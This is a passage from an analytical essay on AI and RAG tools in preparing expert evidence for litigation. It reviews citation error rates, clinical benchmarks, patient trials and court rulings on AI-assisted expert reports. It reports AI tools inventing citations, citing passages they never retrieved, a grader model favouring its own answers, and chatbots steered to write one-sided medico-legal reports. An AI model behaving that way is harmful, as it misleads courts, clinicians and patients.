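Even a low error rate matters in a long document. Suppose that a tool gets 2% of its citations wrong, either because the source does not exist or because it does not support the statement. (The figure is an illustration. The Stanford rates are per answer, and an answer may contain several citations.) If errors are independent, the chance that all 30 citations in a report are sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 55%. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

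1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

| Error rate per citation | 10 citations | 30 citations | 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

The tool would need an error rate of about 0.17%, or one wrong citation in 585, to reduce the chance of at least one error in 30 citations to 5%.

Checking every citation is far better than spot-checking, even if the checker is fallible. If someone perfectly checks ten of the 30 citations and corrects any errors, the chance that at least one of the other 20 is wrong is still about 33%. If someone checks all 30 and catches nine errors in ten, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% per citation, and the chance that the report contains an error falls to about 6%.

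Errors are probably not independent. A tool that gets one case wrong may cite it five times, and a search restricted to the wrong jurisdiction may make a whole section unreliable. At the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more reports with none, but a report with one error is likely to have others. One bad citation is therefore a good reason to recheck everything the tool wrote on that topic.

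Some errors also escape automated checks. Software can quickly confirm that a case exists, and a citator such as Westlaw's KeyCite can flag that a later court has overruled it. Thomson Reuters argues that such aids typically let users identify inaccurate answers quickly. But neither check would have caught the tool's account of *Doo v. Packwood*, a Californian case about a covenant that barred a grocery store from a building. The tool described the covenant as potentially unenforceable, which was the trial court's finding, but the appeal court had reversed it. A hurried reader who opened the judgment might even find the trial court's conclusion there and take it as confirmation.

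Statements of law without citations also need to be checked, and this takes a separate search because there is no cited case to read. Magesh and colleagues found many instances in which Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software suppressed citations to cases that carried a warning flag after the model had written the sentence.

Checking 30 citations at ten minutes each takes five hours, which may use up much of the time the tool saved. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without developing hard metrics, because checking the output made efficiency gains difficult to measure. An author who is short of time would do better to cite fewer sources and read all of them. At a 2% error rate, cutting a report from 30 citations to ten lowers the chance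 of at least one error from 45% to 18% before any checking.

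## How accurate clinical evidence tools are

Clinical guidelines are convenient for testing RAG systems because graders can look up the correct answer in a known document. Two German teams have tested models this way, with and without access to the guideline.

### Tests on oral cancer and stroke guidelines

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions on the 2021 German guideline for oral cavity cancer. Most asked for a fact or the strength of a recommendation, and only five described a patient. Five models answered each question from training alone, then again with five passages retrieved from the 156-page guideline. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the tested models, compared each answer with the guideline's answer and scored its accuracy from 1 to 5. It also flagged hallucinations,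 meaning claims that contradicted the guideline or established knowledge, or that included invented details.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Hallucinations without | Hallucinations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
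| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

Across the five models, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. The 42% may overstate how often the models made false statements, because the grader worked from one German guideline from 2021 and could have marked down sound advice based on a newer or foreign guideline.

The hallucination rate also depends heavily on who is grading and how strictly. In the study's first round, three surgeons flagged hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers. When the surgeons and Claude later scored the same 650 answers, the overall rate was 16.5% for the surgeons and 18.2% for Claude, so the surgeons seem to have applied a stricter standard the second time.

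Vollmer and colleagues deleted the citations so that the surgeons would grade without knowing which answers came from retrieval, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. The researchers therefore put less weight on the surgeons' scores. They also concede that Claude's agreement with the surgeons does not show that Claude was free of the same bias. Their firmest evidence is the search logs, in which the right section of the guideline was among the top five passages 92% of the time.

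The other team, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), tested older models on two German guidelines, one for acute stroke and one for narrowed carotid arteries. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, a neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded the answers to 85 questions. GPT-4o-mini got 20.0% fully correct without retrieval and 57.6% with it, while its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. The best of the four models with retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 70.6% correct and 10.6% wrong. The graders considered the rest of its answers inaccurate but harmless. Neither grader knew which model had produced an answer, but the neuroradiologist had helped to write the questions.

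The four models with retrieval gave 50 wrong answers in total, and Vach and colleagues traced 40 of these to the search. Some retrieved passages covered the wrong procedure, such as stenting when the question was about surgery to clear the artery, and others contained tables that the software had made unreadable. In eight cases the model had the right passage but misread it, for example by giving the wrong age limits for a skull operation.

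### When retrieval helps and when it does harm

In both studies, the corpus was small and contained the answer, which is the best case for retrieval. In the study with 18 medical experts, the system searched more than 50 million articles and passages, and retrieval made the answers slightly worse.

Retrieval also helps most when the model does not already know the answer. On the 50 oral cancer questions, GPT-5 gained 0.30 points and DeepSeek 0.36. Neither gain was statistically significant, though a model that starts above 4 on a five-point scale has little room to improve. On 25 further questions taken from the guideline's recommendations, GPT-5 gained 0.64 points and DeepSeek 1.24, both clear improvements. So a strong model may gain little from retrieval on general medical knowledge but still need the guideline for the exact wording or grade of a recommendation, which an expert report may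 well have to quote.

Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the passage the model receives. When Vollmer and colleagues skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, it scored 4.96 and produced no hallucinations. They tested only one model this way, but the result suggests that an expert who already knows which guideline applies should give the tool the relevant section rather than rely on the search.

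Retrieving a poor passage can turn a good answer into a bad one, because the model tends to follow the passage. Tu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Imperatives for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Clinical Nursing*, give the example of a nurse who asks a RAG tool how to prevent pressure sores. Newer guidance calls for an individual schedule and closer monitoring of high-risk patients, but the tool retrieves a 2014 guideline that recommends turning the patient every two hours. The nurse follows it and misses early signs of a deep injury. This example is an illustration, not a measured result. In a lawsuit over care given in 2015, the 2014 guideline would probably be the right one to retrieve.

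### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

An operator can also teach a model new material through fine-tuning, which continues its training on specialised examples. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote 600 questions and answers about recovery from surgery, using 450 for fine-tuning and 150 for adjusting the systems. Three clinicians then graded the answers to 150 test questions without knowing which version had written them.

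| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 68.0% |
| RAG | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.7% |
| Fine-tuning and RAG | 97.3% |

The comparison with the unmodified model is unfair. Thirty of the test questions were unrelated to surgery, and the correct response was to decline them. The researchers told the modified versions about such limits on what to answer but gave the unmodified model only the question. A model that answered all 30 would lose 20 percentage points, no matter how well it answered the questions about surgery. The material used to adjust the systems also contained those 30 questions, and another 20 about emergencies, word for word. On the 120 questions about surgery, only the combined version was significantly better than the unmodified model.

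RAG and fine-tuning were about equally accurate, but RAG is the better choice for litigation. Fine-tuning only adds to the model's parametric knowledge, which a date filter cannot remove, and a correct answer would still need a permitted passage to support it. The combined version could provide that passage, but an operator would have to fine-tune the model again whenever the guidance changed.

### OpenEvidence against general assistants

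Two studies published in June 2026 compared the tools that doctors actually use, and they reached opposite conclusions.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. A panel of three AI models graded answers to 500 benchmark questions. Twelve physicians also graded answers to 100 real questions from doctors, with three physicians grading each answer.

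For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare pairs of answers in their own specialty, without knowing which tool had written them. The 620 questions were real ones from doctors. Each tool's main score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. Many comparisons were draws. When physicians compared OpenEvidence directly with GPT-5.5, they rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and equally accurate in the rest.

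The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. The NYU team used real questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues used real questions from OpenEvidence, and doctors probably ask each tool the kinds of question it handles well. This cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also won on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, though by a smaller margin of 14 points.

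Each study also has problems with independence. OpenEvidence alleges that the NYU researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the study and told Spichak that they disclosed their interests as the journal required. In the study that OpenEvidence won, none of the researchers worked for the company, but it ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the respondents already had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, though less strongly.

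The NYU study's use of AI graders is another weakness. Feng and colleagues had three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models mostly picked the same winner, but their combined rankings otherwise barely correlated with the physicians', and GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers.

The bigger problem for someone preparing evidence is that physicians' preferences don't show how often a tool is wrong, because a physician can prefer the better of two wrong answers. The physicians in the larger study took a median of about two minutes per comparison, which is too short to read the sources. OpenEvidence had its biggest lead, 39 points, on the quality of its sources, but the physicians who judged this saw only the text of the answers, not the citations.

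A much smaller study comes closer to measuring an error rate. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate. The raters were the study's own authors, and they ran only 80 evaluations. Searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere, which should concern an expert in Japan or England.

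### Whether medical citations support the claims

OpenEvidence's chief executive describes it as a search engine that gives sources for every query (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). SourceCheckup evaluated language models' medical answers for misgrounding by checking whether the cited sources supported each statement. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, it found that working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model used retrieval. The Stanford study found the same problem in legal tools.

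Most later tests are less demanding. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026), medical students compared the model's citations about orthopaedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, an index of medical literature, and found that only 49.34% were correct in every detail. The scoring treated a small typing error as severely as a wrong article, but nobody checked whether the articles supported the claims. *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* (2026) found that OpenEvidence did best on citations among six tools asked about eye surgery, but it judged only whether each source existed and was relevant.

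In the oral cancer study, Vollmer and colleagues used the search logs to check whether the parts of the guideline that each model cited were among the passages it had received. With retrieval, they were 89% of the time for GPT-5 and 51% to 65% of the time for the other four models. So even with a single 156-page document to cite, most of the models often cited parts they had not received. Some of those citations may be correct by luck or from training, but a reader would have to look up every one to know.

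### Effects on doctors and patients

A tool's accuracy matters less if doctors ignore it or follow it when it is wrong. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 American physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that a later trial found a modest improvement when GPT-4 supported doctors through a case in stages.

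The best evidence on how these tools affect patients comes from a trial in 16 clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model built into the medical record. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it, with about 4,700 patients in each group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model. But the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled out a small one.

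The model did improve the officers' records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find a comprehensive note, an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan when the officer had used it. They also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious type of alert, and rated about 92% of its advice as safe. The officers fully followed that advice in only a fifth of the cases.

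An earlier study at the same clinics shows that a high score against guidelines can be misleading. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 answers that GPT-4o had given about real patients in 2024. Of these answers, 99% fully or mostly matched local guidelines, but 115 (7.8%) contained a recommendation that could have harmed the patient, most often an unsuitable drug. In 67 cases, at least part of that advice appeared in the final notes, although follow-up found that no patient had been harmed.

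In the published workflow, GPT-4o worked from the patient's record and fixed instructions and did not search for guidelines. These results therefore concern AI advice in general more than RAG. No comparable trial appears to have measured patient outcomes when doctors use OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

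### Why judging a past case is harder

A tool answering a guideline question is given the facts and has to supply the rule. In a negligence claim, the two sides often disagree about the facts, and the medical records may not resolve the disagreement. Reviewers in the earlier Kenyan study rated 23% of the clinicians' initial notes as totally inadequate or in need of significant improvement. GPT-4o made some of its errors by filling gaps in the notes. In one case, it stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the note did not mention hydration.

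The same mistake could decide the case of the delayed head scan. Suppose the emergency notes record "headache since this morning" and nothing about how it began. A tool that treats the silence as evidence of a gradual headache may conclude that fourteen hours was a reasonable wait. A careful expert would read the witness statements and might give the court separate opinions for a sudden and a gradual headache. Even a thorough record, if written with AI, may be weaker evidence of thorough care than it looks. In the Kenyan trial, the model improved the notes without a proven effect on patients.

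The outcome is also known by the time anyone sues. A reader who knows that the patient had a brain bleed will find warning signs in the notes that were much less obvious on the day. A model given the whole file reads the later scan result along with the first assessment, and the guideline tests don't show whether this changes its judgment. Lawyers can reduce the risk by giving the tool only the records that existed when the doctor made the decision. They could also ask the question twice, with and without the later records, and compare the answers.

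A guideline is only part of the standard of care. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* (2025) describes a system that turns a guideline into a checklist and compares a patient's record with it, which could help an expert find departures from the guideline. But the model was poor at suggesting which guideline to use, so the system's designers left that choice to medical experts. The checklist also cannot show whether a departure was careless or a sensible response to the patient's circumstances.

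An expert panel may judge clinical decisions by a different standard from a court's. In the Kenyan trial, the panel found that 72% of the officers' decisions to follow or reject the model's advice on serious alerts were not clinically justified. A court would not necessarily find those decisions negligent, because under a test like Bolam it would consider how competent clinical officers in similar clinics would have acted. A benchmark for litigation would need closed cases in which the experts on both sides had agreed on that point, with the records cut off at the moment of the disputed decision.

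## Expert reports written with AI: what courts have rejected and accepted

Since 2024, several American judges have ruled on reports that experts prepared with AI. Tests of research tools measure how often an answer is wrong, but courts also want to know how the expert reached the opinion. Most of the experts in these cases used a general chatbot, not a RAG product with a vetted corpus, and few of the cases were medical. Better retrieval would have prevented some of the problems, mainly the invented citations.

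### Invented citations

In 2024, opponents of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes asked a federal court to suspend it. To defend the law, the state's attorney general submitted a declaration (a written statement made under penalty of perjury) from Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication at Stanford, giving background on AI and the dangers of deepfakes. Hancock drafted it with help from GPT-4o, which cited two academic articles that do not exist and listed the wrong authors for a third. The law's opponents noticed the errors, and Hancock admitted them.

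In January 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, excluded Hancock's entire expert declaration and declined to consider a corrected version. Hancock stood by every point he had made, including those that cited invented sources. The judge ruled that even if the points were accurate and the mistake innocent, false citations in a sworn document had destroyed his credibility. She was troubled that he usually used software to check the references in his academic articles but had not done so for the court. She did not fault him for using AI in his research.

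The court in this case rejected evidence that may well have been accurate. The case is less useful as a guide to what happens at trial, because the judge was deciding only whether to suspend the law temporarily. At that stage she did not apply the full test for expert evidence, but made a looser assessment of the witness's competence, personal knowledge and credibility.

The consequences were more serious in *LeDoux v. Outliers*, a Washington case, in August 2026. A US Army nurse had sued the supplement maker Thesis Nootropics, alleging that its products contained amphetamines, which led to a positive drug test and a court-martial, as Yeary recounts on the Drug and Device Law blog. The defence asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when one side lacks the evidence to prove it. The nurse's lawyer responded with an expert's report that cited several academic articles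 an AI tool had invented.

According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026), the court held that the citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. It excluded the report, found that the nurse lacked enough other evidence, and permanently dismissed her claims.

The lawyer had conceded by then that she had a role in preparing the expert reports. She said the false citations came from two AI tools that she did not know how to use, and the experts apparently never checked the citations. That is a failure of independence as well as accuracy, because the experts apparently did not choose the sources themselves.

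In a third case, *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care* in Utah, an expert had to give an opinion on whether certain anaesthesia charges to public health insurance were lawful. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) reports that the plaintiff's side learned only at his deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, that he had used ChatGPT to help draft his report. The report apparently contained many misquotations and wrong citations. The plaintiff's side asked to replace him and the defendants asked the court to exclude him, but the court dismissed the case in September 2025, without objection from either side, before ruling on either request.

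### Calculations that nobody could explain or repeat

In *Matter of Weber*, decided in New York in October 2024, Charles Ranson was the damages expert for the party challenging a trustee's management of a trust. He calculated how far the trust had fallen short of its expected value and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his figures. He could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, identify its sources or explain how it reached its results.

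*Expert Engagement Agreements in the Age of Generative AI* (Bush, 2026) reports that the court ran the query in Copilot on three court computers and got three different figures, none of which matched Ranson's. The mismatch is only weak evidence against Copilot's reliability, because nobody had Ranson's original prompt. The variation between the computers is stronger evidence, because a calculation that changes each time cannot confirm a figure. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this task.

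The judge also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and its answer recommended that experts verify them first. This answer is weak evidence about the accuracy of the calculations, because a language model generates statements about its own reliability in the same way as any other text.

Ranson's valuation had other weaknesses. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* notes that he did not testify about fund fees or taxes, and that the court found the valuation speculative. So *Weber* does not establish that a court would reject an otherwise careful calculation because the expert cross-checked it with a chatbot.

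The same problem arises with software that is not a chatbot. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, decided in Delaware in March 2025, a damages expert used two commercial tools to help value eight patents. He could not explain how one of them, Derwent, calculated its impact score for each patent. He understood the other, IPlytics, but had given its input factors, including the number of inventors, equal weight without any reason to think they reflected a patent's value. The court excluded his testimony. Dyer and colleagues treat the case as a warning about tools the expert cannot explain, but the ruling on IPlytics also shows that an expert who understands a tool must still justify using it for the question in dispute.

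A medical expert who uses AI to estimate how much a delay reduced a patient's chance of recovery would need to be able to reproduce the number and explain why the studies behind it apply to that patient. Citing a real study would not be enough if the percentage came from the model.

### Opinions that courts let in

In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a product liability case in New York, an expert proposed an alternative design and used ChatGPT to confirm it. In April 2025, the court denied the other side's request to exclude him. Greenberg Traurig explains that he had written the report from decades of experience and used ChatGPT only afterward, to check his conclusions.

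Ranson also described his use of AI as a cross-check, so that description alone does not protect an expert. The expert in *Ferlito* had a sufficient basis for his opinion without ChatGPT, whereas the court found Ranson's valuation unreliable even apart from the cross-check.

In a large group of lawsuits over blood pressure drugs containing the impurity NDMA, a toxicologist, Dr Sawyer, gave an opinion on whether the impurity caused harm. He had used an AI tool to find literature, and by the plaintiff's own count his report contained ten incorrect citations, some to articles that do not exist. Thomas Vanaskie, a retired appeals judge appointed by the court as special master for parts of the litigation, still admitted the opinion in September 2025. He found that it otherwise rested on sound scientific method, and that the other side could question Sawyer about the citations in front of the jury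 and perhaps recover some costs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) reproduces his reasoning.

The two sides disagreed about how much the false citations mattered. The plaintiff argued that they were mostly in a two-page section of general background and did not affect the causation analysis. The defendants replied that Sawyer had admitted copying wording from the fake sources, and that his opinion on causation relied on them. They also said he had first testified that the articles were real and that he had read them. No higher judge settled the point, because the district judge decided the case for the defence on other grounds and treated the appeal as moot. The defendants can raise the objection again if Sawyer testifies in a related case.

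This decision is hard to reconcile with *Kohls*. The court there excluded Hancock, who had cited two invented articles and promptly admitted it. Sawyer made more errors and, if the defendants are right, first denied them, but the special master allowed him to testify. Judges probably disagree about whether false citations undermine an expert's method or only the expert's credibility. The outcomes may also differ because the judge in *Kohls* was weighing the evidence herself, while a jury would have judged Sawyer after hearing him cross-examined, but that would not explain why the Washington court also excluded its expert before any trial.

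A court can also strike only the affected part of an expert's evidence, rather than accept or reject all of it. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case in California, an expert for Anthropic gave evidence on how many of its chatbot's prompts and outputs the company should have to produce. Someone on Anthropic's side used its own model, Claude, to format the citations, and Claude gave one real article a false title and authors, though the link was correct. In May 2025 the court struck only the paragraph with the false citation, but it also found that the error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration.

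The opinions in *Ferlito* and *Concord* would still stand without the AI tool's contribution, and the special master thought that Sawyer's would too. Whether an opinion can stand on its own does not explain the decision in *Kohls*, since Hancock maintained that all his points were correct without the invented sources. An expert therefore cannot count on being allowed to remove the bad citations and keep the rest.

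The comparison also depends on knowing what the expert thought before using the tool. A dated draft would be good evidence of this. Without one, the court has only the expert's word that the conclusion came first. A matching answer from the chatbot adds little if the question revealed which answer the expert hoped for.

### The Watson Grinding trial

Some reports cite real sources but still raise doubts about whether the opinion is the expert's own. In January 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a manufacturing plant in Houston, killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Federal investigators traced it to flammable gas leaking from a degraded and badly crimped hose. People affected by the blast sued 3M, alleging among other things that it had not properly serviced the plant's gas detection system. 3M hired an expert, Autenrieth, whose report defended the company's standard of care.

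Koebler (2026), in *'Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault'*, published Autenrieth's ChatGPT prompts from the court records. Autenrieth gave ChatGPT the conclusion to argue for, requesting "an exceptional expert witness report" that would show how 3M was "0% at fault".

Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that Autenrieth's deposition stopped for three hours while he collected 350 pages of conversations. In one of them he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked ChatGPT what he was looking at. The question looks bad for a specialist, but it does not show on its own whether he failed to recognise the equipment or was testing the chatbot.

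3M then tried to disqualify Autenrieth, and the plaintiffs took the unusual step of calling him to the stand themselves. Irish Legal News reported that he admitted ChatGPT had created most of the report but maintained that he was qualified to give the opinion (*US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*).

The plaintiffs' lawyers went further than this admission. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, they claimed that ChatGPT wrote more than 80% of the expert's report and that he had designed it to favour 3M. The 80% figure remains their allegation. The prompts are strong evidence for the second claim, but they do not show whether he believed 3M was blameless before he opened ChatGPT. An expert who had inspected the evidence and honestly reached that view could have typed the same prompts. Typing them would still have been a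 mistake, because nobody could then separate his reasoning from an argument written to order.

In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from a law firm in the case. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

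The prompts may have hurt 3M, but the verdict does not show by how much, because other juries reached very different results on claims about the same explosion. National Law Review's *Harris County Jury Awards $118.7 Million in Second Watson Grinding Explosion Trial* reports that one jury found 3M 49% responsible and awarded five plaintiffs $118.7 million. Another jury, in May 2026, found that 3M was not responsible at all, according to *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion* (Martínez, 2026). The 30% finding falls between these two, and the plaintiffs differed from trial to trial.

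### Two models with opposite instructions

*Generative artificial intelligence in forensic medicine* (Ministeri, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian experiment in which researchers deliberately steered AI reports in medical cases. They took ten real claims from the files of the Institute of Legal Medicine in Catania, which had advised the hospitals. The institute had concluded that the hospital was liable in five claims and not liable in the other five. The researchers excluded cases in which the patient had died because they also wanted to compare estimates of permanent impairment.

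They set up two customised versions of ChatGPT and gave both the same core reference works on liability, causation and the assessment of injury. They instructed one version to look for departures from good practice and to support the patient's claim when scientifically plausible. They instructed the other to emphasise the hospital's compliance with guidelines and to exclude or reduce its liability when the evidence justified this. Each version then received the same medical records and wrote a report without further prompting. A single medico-legal expert compared these reports with those that human experts had written in the same cases.

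| | Patient's model | Hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the clinical summary (out of 3) | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Match with human reasoning, hospital not liable (out of 10) | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Match with human reasoning, hospital liable (out of 10) | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Impairment estimates very close to the human ones | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| References that were invented or impossible to verify | 17 of 56 | 7 of 67 |

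The models summarised the records about equally well but differed when they had to judge them. In each group of cases, the model whose instructions favoured the side the institute had found to be right matched the human experts' reasoning better. However, with five cases in each group, neither difference was statistically significant.

Ministeri and colleagues also report the agreement between the two models as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.80 for the clinical summaries and 0.17 for impairment. These figures are based on the assessor's marks, not the content of the reports. Two summaries could both earn full marks while stressing different facts. For impairment, a kappa of 0.17 means that the two models got the same mark in two of the five cases, and five cases are too few to conclude much from.

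The most worrying result is that 30% of the references from the patient's model and 10% of those from the hospital's model were fabricated or impossible to verify. The researchers had told both models to cite only guidelines and papers indexed in PubMed or Scopus that were valid at the time of treatment. They suggest that the argumentative stance may have affected this. Perhaps a model instructed to find fault runs out of real support sooner and invents the rest. The difference between the models was statistically significant, but the test treated all 123 references as independent. They came from just 20 reports, so one bad report could have contributed several of the faulty references.

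Other limits make the study more a demonstration than a measurement. One assessor did all the scoring, using a system that nobody had validated. The study did not include a third version with neutral instructions, or report running the same version twice on one case. Chatbots can give different answers to identical requests, as the court in *Weber* found with Copilot, so the instructions may not explain all of the divergence. The standard for a good report was also agreement with human experts who had themselves worked for one side or the other.

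### How the question selects the evidence

Good retrieval would not have made either Italian report independent. The search results depend on the user's question, and the model then follows the user's instructions when it writes, so the user can influence the result at both steps without changing the corpus.

The case of the delayed head scan shows how this could happen with perfect sources. Suppose that a corpus contains nine passages on how quickly hospitals should scan patients with a sudden severe headache. Five recommend a scan within six hours, and four describe circumstances in which a longer wait is acceptable. The system passes the best four passages to the model. (The passages are invented.)

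If the hospital's expert asks, "Why was a fourteen-hour wait reasonable?", the search may return the four passages on acceptable delays, while the patient's expert, asking why the wait was dangerous, may get four of the passages that recommend a quick scan. Often the search will return a mixture, because passages for and against a delay use similar words. Even then, the model can build the requested argument from the passages that support it and leave out the rest.

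Both answers could be faithful to the retrieved text, and every source could be a respected guideline that was in force in 2019 and that both sides can read. The answers would then meet all three requirements that Ishihara and colleagues propose (permitted sources, faithfulness and the right date), but each would still mislead a judge who saw only that one. An expert in England who relied on either would probably also break the rule that experts must set out the range of opinion.

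The requirements therefore also need a safeguard for the wording of the question put to the system. If the court or its technical adviser uses the system, letting both parties comment on the wording in advance might work. Experts hired by the parties prepare their reports in private, so the other side has to see their questions afterwards.

A federal court in Connecticut has required disclosure of the AI prompts behind an expert's testimony. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, had sued Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven. A research assistant to its expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, used GPT-4o to search a large set of documents. The model returned lists of document numbers, and Oreskes described the process in her testimony as using "AI as a sieve". According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*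 (2026), a magistrate judge ordered the group in May 2026 to hand over the prompts because they were part of her method. A district judge upheld the order in November, adding that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions.

The ruling is about what Shell may see and does not decide whether the search was slanted, but its reasoning fits the head scan example well. Even if an expert reads every selected document carefully and writes the whole report herself, the prompt has still determined which documents she did not read.

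### Are human experts any more independent?

Human experts can be partisan too. A solicitor chooses the expert, writes the letter of instruction and can decline to use an unhelpful report. Ministeri and colleagues point out that opposing experts often reach very different conclusions from the same records, partly because they use the literature selectively. In their ten cases, the human reports for hospitals cited an average of seven references each, but those for patients averaged only 0.2, so readers had almost no sources to check.

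On this view, AI could make bias easier to expose. An expert who has always favoured hospitals may not notice the habit, and no record exists of the papers he or she considered and left out. Autenrieth had written out his approach in his prompts, so the plaintiffs could question him about it in front of a jury. Without the prompts, they would have had to infer from the report alone that he had set out to defend 3M.

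This is a good argument for saving prompts, but it holds only if experts save them. Ranson could not remember his. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that the Conservation Law Foundation objected that the order would require it to disclose prompts that do not exist. If an expert loses the record, the opponent is no better off than with a purely human opinion, and may be worse off if polished references make the report look more objective.

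A saved conversation may also not show that the AI was steered toward one side. In the Italian study, the partisan instructions were in files that the researchers had uploaded in advance. Someone who saw only the medical records and the finished report would have found nothing suspicious. The record therefore has to include the standing instructions and the uploaded documents. Even then it may not reveal bias, because experts who have read about the Watson Grinding trial will know not to type "0% at fault", and a lawyer can explain by telephone what the client needs before the expert types a neutral question.

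Human and AI partisanship also differ in speed. The Italian models wrote their reports within seconds, so a lawyer or expert could generate ten versions and keep the most helpful one. Hiring ten human experts for the same purpose would be expensive and much harder to hide.

Asking a model for a one-sided argument can be proper. A barrister preparing to cross-examine an expert needs the best case against the report, and experts can use the same method to look for weaknesses in their own opinions. The expert in the head scan case could ask for the strongest evidence on each side, read the sources, and explain in the report why one side is more convincing. If Autenrieth had also asked ChatGPT to show how 3M was at fault, and had addressed the answer in his report, his other prompt would have been much easier to defend.

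## Admitting AI-assisted and AI-produced opinions in United States courts

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions for expert testimony in the federal courts. The court in *LeDoux* excluded the report with invented citations under this rule. Most American malpractice claims go to state courts, though a federal court could hear the case of the delayed head scan if the patient and the hospital were from different states. Many states have rules like the federal one, but New York courts still ask whether specialists in the field generally accept the expert's method.

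The test for admission depends on how the AI output reaches the court.

| Use of AI | Example | Test for admission |
|---|---|---|
| An expert uses AI only to search | A doctor asks for studies on scan times and reads them | Rule 702, applied to the doctor's own reasoning |
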